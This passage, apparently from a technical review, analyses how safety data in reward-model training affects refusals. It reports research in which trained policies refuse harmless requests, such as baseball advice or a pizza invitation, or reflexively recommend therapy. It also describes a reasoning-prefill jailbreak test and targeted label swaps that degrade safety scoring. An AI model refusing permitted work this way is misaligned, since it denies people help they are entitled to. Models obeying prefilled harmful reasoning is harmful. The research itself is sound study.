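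The helpful-only model scores the harmful answer above the refusal about nine times in ten, and almost always on the dangerous subset. Adding the harmless half of the training data raises accuracy on the 490 should-refuse items from 11% to 62%, but lowers it on the should-respond items by 27 points. This trade-off is similar to the larger of the two that Peng and colleagues got by correcting refusal labels.

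The harmless-only model has the best Safety score, although it ranks responses correctly for only 6% of the harmless requests. It beats the mixed model by 2.5 points because RewardBench has nearly twice as many should-refuse items as should-respond items. If the sizes of the two XSTest subsets are swapped, as they seem to be in the published averages, the harmless-only model scores 77, 12 points more than the mixed model's 65, and the helpful-only model scores 28. If both kinds of request count equally, the mixed model leads with 63, and the other two score 51.

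The mixed and harmless-only models rank in opposite orders on two other benchmarks, as the benchmarks' designs would suggest. On RM-Bench, which Liu and colleagues score by averaging results for the two kinds of request, the mixed model gets 71, the harmless-only model 54 and the helpful-only model 50. On the Safety category of RewardBench 2, which has no separate score for harmless requests, the harmless-only model gets 70 and the mixed model 33.

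The chat scores hardly moved. Weighting the subsets in the same way gives Chat scores of 84.2 for the helpful-only model and 82.3 for the mixed one. Chat Hard went from 36.4 to 35.1, a net loss of six items out of 456. Even a very large dose of harmlessness data did little to chat comparisons while costing a great deal on harmless requests that sound dangerous. (Chat Hard had little room to fall here, since both models were already far below chance.)

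### Why the harmless-only model does well on Chat Hard

The harmless-only model scores 61.8 on Chat Hard, about 25 points above the other two models. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to answers that look helpful but mislead. The model's other chat results make this hard to believe. Its Chat score is 27. It scores the better answer higher only 18% of the time on AlpacaEval Easy, the subset that pairs GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, and 36% of the time on MT-Bench Easy, which pairs answers rated 10 with answers rated 1.

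A simpler explanation is that it disfavours whichever answer looks more helpful, which helps on adversarial items but hurts on ordinary ones, as seemed to happen with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat.

We can check this by reversing all of the helpful-only model's rankings, so that it always prefers the answer it used to score lower. The reversed model would not have better judgement, but its accuracy on each subset would be 100% minus the original model's accuracy.

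| Chat Hard subset | Items | Helpful-only | Helpful-only, reversed | Mixed | Harmless-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | 64.0 | 36.0 | 64.1 | 49.4 |
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | 61.4 | 38.6 | 57.2 | 44.4 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | 23.5 | 76.5 | 21.4 | 74.3 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | 22.8 | 77.2 | 22.3 | 64.7 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | 40.7 | 59.3 | 43.4 | 63.7 |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | 20.7 | 79.4 | 20.9 | 65.5 |
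| *Items right, of 456* | | 166 | 290 | 160 | 282 |
| *Chat Hard score* | | 36.4 | 63.6 | 35.1 | 61.8 |

The reversed model scores 16 on Chat, 63.6 on Chat Hard (slightly above the harmless-only model) and 62.1 on Safety (about the same as the mixed model). The harmless-only model's results therefore look much like those of a helpful model with its preferences reversed, with some noise. The match isn't exact. For example, the harmless-only model does better than the reversed model on LLMBar Natural and MT-Bench Hard, though not better than chance on either.

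Training on the harmless half would be expected to produce this result. If close to half of its preferred replies are failures to answer, then evasiveness predicts which reply is preferred, and nothing in the data would correct a reward model that also scored evasive replies higher on a question about bread dough. The harmless-only models are an extreme case of what the toy reward predicted for plain refusals, with Chat Hard rising while ordinary Chat falls. A team that looked only at Safety and Chat Hard would choose the harmless-only model over the mixed one, because it scores higher on both.

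### What "retention" measures

Tanwar and Atanasova also ask how much of what the two specialists can do survives in the mixed model. They take every item that at least one of the single-objective models gets right, and define retention as the fraction of those that the mixed model also gets right:

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{\text{mixed}} \cap (C_{\text{helpful}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}})|}{|C_{\text{helpful}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}}|}$$

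Each C is the set of items a model ranks correctly. Average retention is 0.57 on the chat and reasoning tasks and 0.62 on the safety tasks. Retention is high for ordinary instruction-following (0.96 on AlpacaEval Hard) and for refusing offensive requests (0.87), but low for adversarial chat (0.24 on LLMBar Neighbor). The paper concludes that joint training preserves coarse behaviour but loses more specialised behaviour.

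The measure has a weakness when the specialists have opposite biases. If two specialists disagreed on every item, one of them would always be right, so the denominator would include the whole test set and retention would equal the mixed model's accuracy. The results here are close to that, with retention of 0.33 and accuracy of 31% on Do-Not-Answer, and 0.43 and 42% on the dangerous subset. The low retention on adversarial chat means that the mixed model agreed with the helpful-only model, as its other scores already show. If the harmless-only model got those items right by scoring helpful-looking answers low, the mixed model lost no skill.

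Even where the mixed model ranked responses correctly, its scores were closer to zero than those of the specialist models. Bai and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their preference models, which were well calibrated when trained on helpfulness alone and slightly under-confident when trained on both. This matters for policies because smaller margins give them a weaker training signal in either direction.

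### Shared neurons

To see how the two objectives conflict inside a reward model, Tanwar and Atanasova looked at individual neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer. They ran helpfulness data through the helpful-only model and marked the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation, then did the same with harmlessness data and the harmless-only model. About half of the marked neurons were the same in both, compared with 30% when they drew neurons at random from the same layers. (The paper defines overlap as the shared neurons divided by all the neurons in either set. But it also puts the shared ones at under 5% of all neurons, which fits half of each set better.)

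Switching off the harmless-only model's own marked neurons, by setting their activations to zero, cut XSTest should-refuse accuracy by 27 points and raised should-respond accuracy by 27 points. These nearly equal and opposite changes suggest that the neurons encode a general preference for refusing more than an ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

In the mixed model, switching off the shared neurons lowered average accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by about a point or less. Some individual benchmarks changed much more than the averages when the shared neurons were off. AlpacaEval Easy fell by 19 points while LLMBar Neighbor rose by 14, and XSTest should-refuse accuracy fell by 25 while Do-Not-Answer rose by 7. Nearly all scores that had been far from 50% moved towards it.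 The shared neurons therefore matter to the mixed model's decisions, but removing them mostly makes those decisions more random and doesn't isolate a conflict between safety and helpfulness.

The patching experiment tests for conflict more directly. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the helpful-only model into the mixed model, did the same separately with the harmless-only model, and checked whether the two changes moved accuracy in the same direction. A task scores +1 if they did and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, which means the two changes usually had opposite effects, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons.

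The average on helpfulness tasks was −0.04, too close to zero to show any conflict. This fits the benchmark scores, where adding the harmless half changed the rankings of refusals but barely affected chat. The measure also counts only the direction of changes, so two tiny opposite changes count as much as two large ones.

### Safety features that leave chat alone

A reward model can still keep safety and quality apart when they share neurons, because one neuron can take part in many different patterns of activity. Shi and colleagues looked for these patterns by training a sparse autoencoder on the internal activity of their safety-trained reward models, three quarters of the way through the layers. The autoencoder broke that activity into 16,384 features, with at most 64 active at a time. They ranked the features by how differently each responded to chosen and rejected answers, and had GPT-4o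 rate the top ones for relevance to safety. The filter for preference pairs described earlier uses the 32 features that received the highest rating. One of them responded to refusals of illegal requests, for example, and another to insults.

Multiplying one refusal-related feature by five raised the chosen answer's score by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs, but by only 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. This is a small test of a single feature, but the result is what you would expect if the way the model scores refusals could be changed without affecting how it scores chat.

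The main experiment used the filter's score for each training pair. Let Φ(y) be the total activation of the safe features on answer y minus that of the unsafe ones, and |y| the answer's length in tokens. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\Phi(y_c)}{|y_c|} - \frac{\Phi(y_r)}{|y_r|}$$

The researchers swapped the labels on the highest-scoring pairs, or removed the lowest-scoring ones, and retrained the reward models from scratch. For comparison, they also picked pairs at random and by reward margin.

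| Change to the 102,000 pairs | 1B model, Safety | 1B model, Chat | 3B model, Safety | 3B model, Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 0.5% swapped, by feature score | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| 5% swapped, by feature score | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| 5% swapped, by reward margin | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 5% swapped, at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
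| 4% removed, by feature score | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| 4% removed, at random | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |

Swapping about 510 labels chosen by feature score lowered the smaller model's Safety score by 9 points, while swapping ten times as many at random did not lower it. The number of safety pairs in a mixture is therefore a poor predictor of their influence, as Peng and colleagues' corrections also showed. Swapping by feature score also left the Chat score unchanged, so a team can greatly change how a reward model scores refusals without affecting its performance on easy chat comparisons.

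The evidence that removing pairs helps is much weaker. The largest gain was 1.9 points, or 14 items, in the smaller model. When the researchers tried other layers, numbers of features and autoencoder settings, removing 4% of the pairs gave Safety scores between 91.8 and 93.9, compared with 92.3 with no removal.

Some of the pairs that the method scores low are also worth keeping. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, the chosen answer gives writing advice, and the rejected one is a refusal. That is a good contrast pair, and its score is −1.39. (Another contrast pair, about a backstab in the game *Dark Souls*, scores well above zero, so the filter doesn't single out all of them.)

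Shi and colleagues don't report Chat Hard scores or separate scores for harmful and harmless requests. The 20-point fall in the smaller model's Safety score could be a 31-point loss on should-refuse items with no change on should-respond items, or a larger loss on should-refuse items partly offset by a gain on should-respond items. Only the second would show a trade-off, and the published scores aren't detailed enough to tell which happened. The training data also contained only safety pairs, so there was no helpfulness objective for them to conflict with.

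### Larger models

All the models in these experiments are small by current standards, and small models may handle the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness worse than larger ones. On held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, the smallest SmolLM2 got 70% or 71% right when trained on one half of the data, depending on the half, and 64% when trained on both. At 1.7 billion parameters, the gap was smaller, with 74% or 75% for one half and 73% for both. The largest model is also the only one of the six that got its best Safety score when trained on both halves, at 73 against 66 when trained only on the harmless half.

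Bai and colleagues found the same trend over a much wider range of model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. At every size, models trained only on helpfulness data did far worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. When the data was mixed, larger models were less sensitive to the exact proportions. In a second experiment, they upweighted the harmlessness data by multiplying its loss. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest.

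This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to upweight safety data in a large reward model, but the test's helpfulness comparisons are mostly about topics like cooking, history and holidays. A reward model could keep ranking those correctly while becoming less accurate on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and Tanwar and Atanasova's results for individual models suggest that this happens. The table shows XSTest accuracy before and after adding the harmless half of the data.

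| SmolLM2 size | Should refuse, helpful-only | Should refuse, mixed | Should respond, helpful-only | Should respond, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 13.2 | 69.7 | 87.1 | 66.1 |
| 360 million | 9.5 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 67.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 12.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 | 68.1 |

The larger models gained more on harmful requests, but none of them lost less on harmless ones. Should-respond accuracy fell by 21 points in the smallest model and 27 in the largest. A 1.7-billion-parameter model is about one-thirtieth the size of Anthropic's largest, so the loss may well shrink in larger models, but neither paper measures it at that scale.

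### Older data and no policy

The data probably matter more than the size. HH-RLHF was built with models from 2021 and 2022, and its harmless half has no deliberate contrast pairs to teach a reward model when refusing is wrong. The Skywork mixture had pairs where refusing is right and pairs where it is wrong, and Gemma models trained on it did well on both harmful and harmless requests when the answers matched in style. The 27-point loss is therefore best read as the result of adding a lot of harmlessness data without doing anything to protect harmless requests.

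The vocabulary of the prompts makes this worse. Chehbouni and colleagues found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless half, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpful half. They trained policies on the same comparisons with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. The GPT-2 large policy trained on both halves refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people.

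Tanwar and Atanasova trained no policies, but their results can be roughly compared with those DPO results because both papers used GPT-2 large. Their mixed GPT-2 large reward model scores the refusal higher on 40% of XSTest's safe prompts and 88% of the unsafe ones. The DPO policy refused 34% of the safe prompts and 61% of the unsafe ones, up from about 0.1% of each after training on the helpful half alone. The policy's refusal rates come from searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they also count replies in which it apologises for not understanding the question. The harmless half marks many such replies as preferred, so some of the policy's apparent caution may be imitation of them.

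## What happened to refusals when policies were trained on such rewards

A policy can start refusing more for reasons unrelated to its reward model's data. Developers usually fine-tune the policy on example answers first, and if those include refusals, it learns to imitate them. The choice of prompts for reinforcement learning also matters, because a policy trained mainly on harmful requests gets most of its reward by refusing. Teams that trained a policy with a safety reward have often changed two or three of these factors at once, which makes it hard to attribute the result to the reward.

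### Over-optimised for harmlessness

Early in the project that produced HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. If a user expressed any displeasure, the policy would recommend therapy. The team concluded that training had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

Their evidence comes from training a 52-billion-parameter policy and tracking its reward scores on held-out prompts. On prompts written to provoke harmful answers, the policy scored about as high as the best answers in the comparison data. On the helpfulness prompts, its scores stayed in the ordinary range. The team's explanation is that "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, so the policy only has to learn when to write it. No stock sentence scores well on requests for advice or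 essays.

The data collection made this worse. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but contained little information about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. The team wanted a "hostage negotiator", a policy that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it, but their reward data did little to encourage this behavior.

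The penalty for drifting from the starting policy did little to constrain training. The team set it at 0.001 times the KL divergence, which typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that scores 0.1 points higher has only a 52.5% chance of being preferred. The policy could therefore change a great deal to produce answers that people would barely prefer.

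As a partial fix, the team used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. That changed the prompts and not the reward model's data, so it doesn't tell us what rebalancing the preference pairs would have done. They also give no refusal rates for these policies. (A policy that sends an annoyed user to a therapist hasn't strictly refused anything, so a count of refusals might have missed the problem.)

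Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that policies trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were significantly more harmless than policies trained on helpfulness data alone. That comparison measures harm, so it doesn't show whether the policies also refused harmless requests more often.

### Llama 2's two reward models

For Llama 2-Chat, Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness because it thought a single model might struggle to do well on both. It trained the safety model on 90% safety data, drawn from its own comparisons and the harmless half of HH-RLHF, and 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data especially helped the model rank pairs in which both answers were safe.

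Each model gives an answer a score between 0 and 1. For reinforcement learning, Meta combined the safety score R_s and the helpfulness score R_h as follows:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as a safety prompt, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta had tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe answers. For all other prompts, it relied on the threshold of 0.15 to catch unsafe answers. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers fell below it. Meta then converted the chosen score back to an unbounded scale and normalised it.

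This rule weighs safety against helpfulness for a particular answer only through the threshold. Otherwise it uses one score and ignores the other, so a lot depends on the tag. In one of Meta's examples, the user asks the model to play a woman who has strong opinions about pizza and considers pineapple on it an abomination. The user also suggests going for a slice after work. One version of the model accepts in character. Another declines, calling the conversation unprofessional and the word "abomination" disrespectful.

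| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts in character | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Declines | 0.70 | 0.04 |

If the prompt has no tag, the reward comes from the helpfulness model, which scores the answer in character 4.6 points above declining (before normalisation). If someone had tagged the prompt because of the word "abomination", the reward would come from the safety model, which scores declining 1.1 points higher. Training would then push the policy toward refusing a harmless request, even though neither reward model had changed.

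Meta's figures on over-refusal come from a separate experiment, which varied the policy's training data. Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six versions of the model with between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. It describes this as adjusting the safety data in the reinforcement learning stage, but it cites its supervised fine-tuning recipe, which starts from the pretrained model and makes two passes over the data. Meta used the reward models only to grade the results, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens when a reward model is trained on more safety data.

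With more safety examples, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level. Over-refusal rose on both of Meta's test sets, though the average helpfulness score did not reflect it. Even with all the safety data, over-refusal was only about 0.05% on ordinary helpfulness prompts. It was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. In the same experiment, the model trained on half the safety data accepted the pizza invitation, and the one trained on all of it declined.

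(Meta also compared a policy that saw adversarial prompts during reinforcement learning with one that did not. The adversarial prompts raised safety scores without lowering helpfulness scores. That test varied the prompts, and Meta measured it with reward scores rather than refusal rates.)

### OpenAI's comparison of human and rule-based rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained policies with three kinds of reward and measured both over-refusal and unsafe answers. Each policy went through supervised fine-tuning and then PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

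| Policy | Example answers | Reward | Prompts for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | Helpful conversations | Reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons | Helpfulness prompts |
| Human data | The same, plus ideal answers to safety prompts chosen or written by annotators | Reward model trained on helpfulness and human safety comparisons | Helpfulness and safety prompts |
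| Rule-based | The same helpful conversations, plus synthetic ideal answers to safety prompts | Helpful-only reward model plus a score from written rules | Helpfulness and safety prompts |

The helpful-only policy differs from the other two in every column, so comparing it with them doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The other two use the same prompts but different rewards and example answers.

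Annotators labeled 2,679 of the safety training prompts as ones the policy should refuse outright, 2,679 as ones it should answer, and another 513, about self-harm, as ones it should refuse more gently. The prompts to answer included some borderline cases, such as a request to classify a hateful text. Annotators sampled four answers to each prompt, rated them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer. The resulting comparisons made up about 1% of the reward model's data.

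### Why the human data made the policy refuse everything

The first policy trained on the human data refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. It also had a perfect safety score.

Mu and colleagues traced this to missing contrast pairs. For the harmful prompts, the best answer was a refusal. For the harmless prompts, annotators were supposed to collect varied answers, but the instructions didn't specify how often to include a refusal. Only a third of these prompts had one among the low-rated answers. The reward model was therefore trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and on harmless prompts it gave refusals nearly the same average score as helpful answers.

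The policy refused everything, although under the refusal-odds formula a margin of about zero should leave the refusal rate roughly unchanged. The margin can average near zero even when the refusal scores higher on many prompts. A policy also learns from all its prompts together, so if refusing raises the reward a lot on harmful prompts and barely lowers it on harmless ones, reinforcement learning does little to keep refusals from spreading to the harmless ones.

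To fix the data, the team took every harmless prompt and replaced one of its weaker answers with a refusal from a hand-made list of about 50. This made the numbers of refusals rated good and bad roughly equal. In the earlier toy model, a ratio of 3 to 1 gives refusals a lasting advantage of ln 3, or about 1.1 points, on requests that the reward model can't distinguish, while a ratio of 1 to 1 gives them none. The comparison is rough because each prompt supplied several pairs. The second policy no longer refused everything, but it still refused about 15% of harmless prompts.

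The paper mentions no other change between the two runs, so this is good evidence that contrast pairs in the reward data reduce a policy's over-refusal. As with the refusal labels that Peng and colleagues corrected, a small part of the data had a large effect, since an imbalance within 1% of the mixture ruined the policy. NVIDIA's contrast pairs for Nemotron 3 Nano guard against the same problem.

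### Adding rules to the reward

The rule-based method keeps safety comparisons out of the reward model. Instead, a second language model checks each answer against simple yes-or-no statements, such as whether it contains a short apology, says that it can't comply, judges the user or includes disallowed content. The method turns the resulting probabilities into features φ and adds a weighted sum of them to the ordinary score:

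$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

To choose the weights w, the team generated four answers to each safety prompt. For a harmful prompt, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the harmful content. The fitting procedure adds a penalty whenever the better of two answers doesn't get at least one point more total reward than the other. If the helpful-only reward model scores the harmful answer 2 points above the perfect refusal, the rules must score the refusal 3 points above the harmful answer to avoid the penalty. The fitting takes minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights for each type of prompt.

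The table gives the results for the largest policies, which are comparable in size to GPT-4. Team members rated the answers in the first two columns without knowing which policy had produced them. The team took 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Policy | Unsafe answers, human ratings | Over-refusal, human ratings | Over-refusal, XSTest | Unsafe answers, WildChat |
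|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 30.7% |
| Human data (corrected) | 0.0% | 15.3% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Rule-based | 2.7% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Judging by its standard errors, the first column seems to count harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so it understates how often the policies complied with harmful requests. The WildChat column is more informative, although the grader used for it is also part of the rule-based reward. Two other safety classifiers rank the policies in the same order.

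Rewards based on human data made the policy almost perfectly safe but increased its over-refusal eightfold. It refused to give the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball, while the other two policies gave advice. Rewards based on rules removed most of that over-refusal but raised the rate of unsafe answers on WildChat from 0.2% to 4%. Which policy is better depends on what the unsafe answers contain and how many users ask for them.

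Mu and colleagues combine the two human-rated results into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high. The rule-based policy scores 97.1, the helpful-only policy 95.8 and the human-data policy 91.7. The helpful-only policy scores higher than the human-data policy even though it gives unsafe answers to nearly a third of harmful WildChat prompts, while the human-data policy gives almost none. The F1 score is therefore a poor substitute for the two separate rates.

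Two further experiments with smaller policies better isolate the effect of the reward. In the first, the team kept the human-data policy's example answers, prompts and reward model, and only added the rules to the reward, which reduced over-refusal by 16 points. In the second, they made the same addition with a reward model trained on outdated safety data. Over-refusal fell by 10 points and safety improved.

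The example answers and the mix of prompts also affected safety and refusals. When the team kept the rules but left out the synthetic example answers, the policy was safe but refused more harmless prompts. When they kept the examples but left out the rules, it was only moderately safer than the helpful-only policy. Raising the share of harmful prompts in reinforcement learning, with the reward unchanged, made the policy safer but also made it refuse more harmless prompts. Anthropic's fix had lowered that share.

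Grader quality also strongly affected over-refusal. With the smallest grader, the total reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 33% of the relevant comparisons on prompts the policy should answer, but in only 5% on prompts it should refuse outright. With the largest grader, these error rates fell to 1.5% and 0.3%, and the trained policies refused fewer harmless prompts.

### A refusal judge on harmless prompts

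OpenAI's rules penalise needless refusals directly. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* does the same, using GPT-5-mini as a refusal judge that supplies half of the reward on harmless prompts. Its policy is a small model (1.5 billion parameters) that reasons in text before it answers.

The paper's title refers to a separate pair of "competing" rewards, which apply only to harmful prompts. One rewards harmful ideas in the reasoning and equals the reasoning's highest harm score from a moderation model, capped at 0.3. The other rewards a safe final answer and equals 1 minus the answer's highest harm score. The paper proposes that a policy gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones by working through the unsafe reading of a request. Because the moderation model scores only content, a flat refusal and a useful safe answer can earn nearly the same reward, unlike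 in a dataset of refusal pairs.

Half the prompts were harmful and half were harmless, and about a tenth of the harmless ones came from OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts that tend to trigger refusals. The researchers trained three versions with the same starting model, prompts and underlying reward models. They tested safety against two automated jailbreak attacks, and compliance on three sets of harmless prompts that look harmful.

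| Reward on harmful prompts | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Safety of the answer only | 0.892 |
| Both rewards, applied to the whole text | 0.910 |
| Each reward applied only to its own part of the text | 0.930 |

All three versions used the refusal judge, so the differences between them don't show what it contributed. The gains come from how the policy was rewarded on harmful prompts, so over-refusal doesn't depend only on the reward for harmless prompts.

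The combined score needs care as well. It is a quadratic mean of the safety rate s and the compliance rate c:

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2 + c^2}{2}}$$

This formula favours unbalanced policies, unlike an F1 score. A policy that resists every attack but answers only 86% of harmless prompts gets 0.933, which is more than a policy that scores 93% on both. A policy that refuses everything gets 0.71, which is more than one that scores 70% on both. Without the separate rates, a higher combined score therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that its method reduces over-refusal.

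The middle version also had a problem during training that resembles Anthropic's. Its answers to harmful prompts became safe early on, leaving little room for improvement. As training continued, its reasoning grew more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and its answers to those prompts became less helpful.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) varied the safety reward while keeping the starting policy, prompts and helpfulness reward the same. Their own reward model reads a set of written safety rules and the conversation, then estimates whether the answer follows the rules, so a developer can change the rules without retraining it. Most of its training pairs show one conversation under a stricter and a looser version of the same rule, so they teach it about the severity of violations rather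 than about refusing.

The team used this model, called CSRM, to train Mistral-7B-Instruct for five settings with different rules, including a film production company and a language-learning service. None of these rules appeared in CSRM's training. Each answer's reward was its safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score. For comparison, the team replaced CSRM with LlamaGuard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, or with an ordinary Llama 3.1 model.

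They also used two training methods. Reward distillation trains the policy on fixed pairs of its own answers until its relative preference between them matches the ratio of their rewards. REINFORCE++ is a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy keeps writing new answers. The table averages the results over the five settings, with safety on a scale from 0 to 1 and helpfulness apparently out of 5.

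| Safety reward | Distillation, safety | Distillation, helpfulness | REINFORCE++, safety | REINFORCE++, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.70 | 4.83 | 0.73 | 4.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.87 | 4.12 | 0.90 | 3.61 |
| CSRM | 0.88 | 4.30 | 0.81 | 4.80 |

(Under REINFORCE++, the paper prints identical LlamaGuard figures for two of the settings, which may be a copying error.)

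With distillation, the policy trained with CSRM was slightly more helpful and slightly safer than the one trained with the ordinary Llama model. With reinforcement learning, it was much more helpful but less safe, and this held in all five settings. Switching from distillation to reinforcement learning made the CSRM policy more helpful and less safe, while it had the opposite effect on the Llama policy. A reward model's ranking of answers therefore doesn't determine how a policy will balance helpfulness and safety.

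Jiang and colleagues interpret the low helpfulness of the Llama-trained policies as over-refusal. This is plausible, especially since the reward was the product of two scores, so a low score on either one reduced it. But they report no refusal rates, and an answer can also be unhelpful because it is vague or cautious.

The reported XSTest and OR-Bench results measure how well the reward model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Each model classified a made-up answer consisting of the word "Sure" followed by the prompt. CSRM got the best F1 scores, 0.94 and 0.83, against 0.91 and 0.63 for the ordinary Llama model. These scores are not refusal rates for the policies trained with CSRM.

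### Where the trade-off goes when the signals are separate

Separate rewards for safety and helpfulness still need a rule that turns them into one number, and that rule can decide whether the policy refuses. Suppose a refusal scores 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness, and a compliant answer to the same borderline request scores 0.40 and 0.90. (These scores are invented.)

| Rule | Refusal | Compliant answer | Which wins |
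|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's rule, prompt tagged | 0.95 | 0.40 | Refusal |
| Llama 2's rule, prompt not tagged | 0.20 | 0.90 | Compliance |
| Safety × helpfulness | 0.19 | 0.36 | Compliance |
| Safety² × helpfulness | 0.18 | 0.14 | Refusal |

The scores are the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from the rule. Squaring the safety score here turns a policy that answers into one that refuses. Jiang and colleagues tested a similar adjustment in one setting, rescaling the safety reward before combining it with helpfulness. The trained policies moved between safer and more helpful behaviour.

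OpenAI's weights work in much the same way. When Mu and colleagues set them by hand instead of fitting them, the policies generally refused more harmless prompts, and some became safer. When they multiplied the hand-set weights by ten, the policy was about as safe as the human-data policy but still refused far fewer harmless prompts.

When a rule sets the balance between safety and helpfulness, a developer can change a weight in minutes, while collecting new human comparisons may take weeks. Strengthening the safety signal also doesn't have to alter the helpfulness model's scores, as it can when one model learns both from a mixture. The trade-off can also become milder. In the setting where Jiang and colleagues varied the emphasis, policies trained with CSRM had a better combination of safety and helpfulness than those trained with the other reward models at every point they tried. Better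 information about which answers are unsafe improves the available trade-offs, and the combining rule determines which one is used.

Hard cases remain a problem, though. Llama 2's rule needs a tag for each prompt, and OpenAI's method needs each prompt labelled as calling for an answer or a refusal before it can apply the right rules. OpenAI used automatic labels for this, and human labellers agreed with 85% of the labels that called for an answer and 90% of those that called for an outright refusal. When a label is wrong, the reward reinforces the wrong behaviour. Requests that are hard for a single reward model to score are likely to be hard to label too.

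### Safety rewards that left under-refusal

Training a policy with a safety reward doesn't guarantee that it will refuse what it should. The policy for an Arab publisher, trained with LlamaGuard 3 as the safety reward, had an average safety score of only 0.62 after reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that LlamaGuard learned a fixed set of harm categories, so it may not penalise answers that break a particular publisher's rules.

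CSRM does account for those rules, but the policy trained with it reached only 0.77 in the same setting, compared with 0.92 for the policy trained with the ordinary Llama model. The product may be part of the cause, since a very helpful answer can outscore a refusal even if the safety model rates that answer as more likely than not to break the rules.

In Llama 2, the helpfulness model scores an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt whenever the answer's safety score is 0.15 or more, and 45% of the unsafe answers in Meta's test set scored that high. The helpfulness model may then reward the answer for being thorough. Meta meant its tags to cover prompts likely to draw unsafe answers, so the share of unsafe answers scored for helpfulness in training was probably lower.

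The policy trained with competing rewards was safer than the two other versions but still vulnerable when an attacker controlled the start of its reasoning. The researchers replaced the opening sentences of its reasoning with harmful ones and let it continue. On harmful prompts from Fortress, a set about national security and public safety, its answers averaged a safety score of 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the version rewarded only for safe answers. On an easier set, the scores were 0.90 and 0.87.

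Over-refusal and under-refusal can also occur in the same policy. OpenAI's policy trained with outdated safety data refused many harmless prompts, but it must also have been giving unsafe answers, because adding the rules made it safer as well as more willing to answer. When Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 answers, the number that people had labelled for the rule-based method, the resulting policy was slightly worse than the full human-data policy on both safety and over-refusal. They suspect that so few comparisons couldn't teach the reward model where the refusal boundary lies.

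## Do benchmark scores predict how a trained policy behaves?

Scoring an 8-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes, while training a single policy took Malik and colleagues two days on 16 GPUs. A team that has doubled its refusal pairs would much rather predict the effect on its policy from a benchmark score than train the policy and count refusals.

Lambert and colleagues suggested something similar for the original RewardBench. They sorted published models into three groups by their safety results and proposed using the benchmark as a quick check of a model's safety behaviour, "especially when trained with DPO". They also wrote that correlating the scores with usefulness in reinforcement learning was a crucial next step, and that their experiments on this were still under way.

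### When the reward model is the policy

A DPO model needs no further training on its own reward, so the network that RewardBench scores is the one that answers users. A separate reward model affects users only through a policy trained on it, and what that policy learns also depends on the prompts, the KL penalty and the starting policy. RewardBench therefore makes more sense as a quick check for DPO models than for separate reward models.

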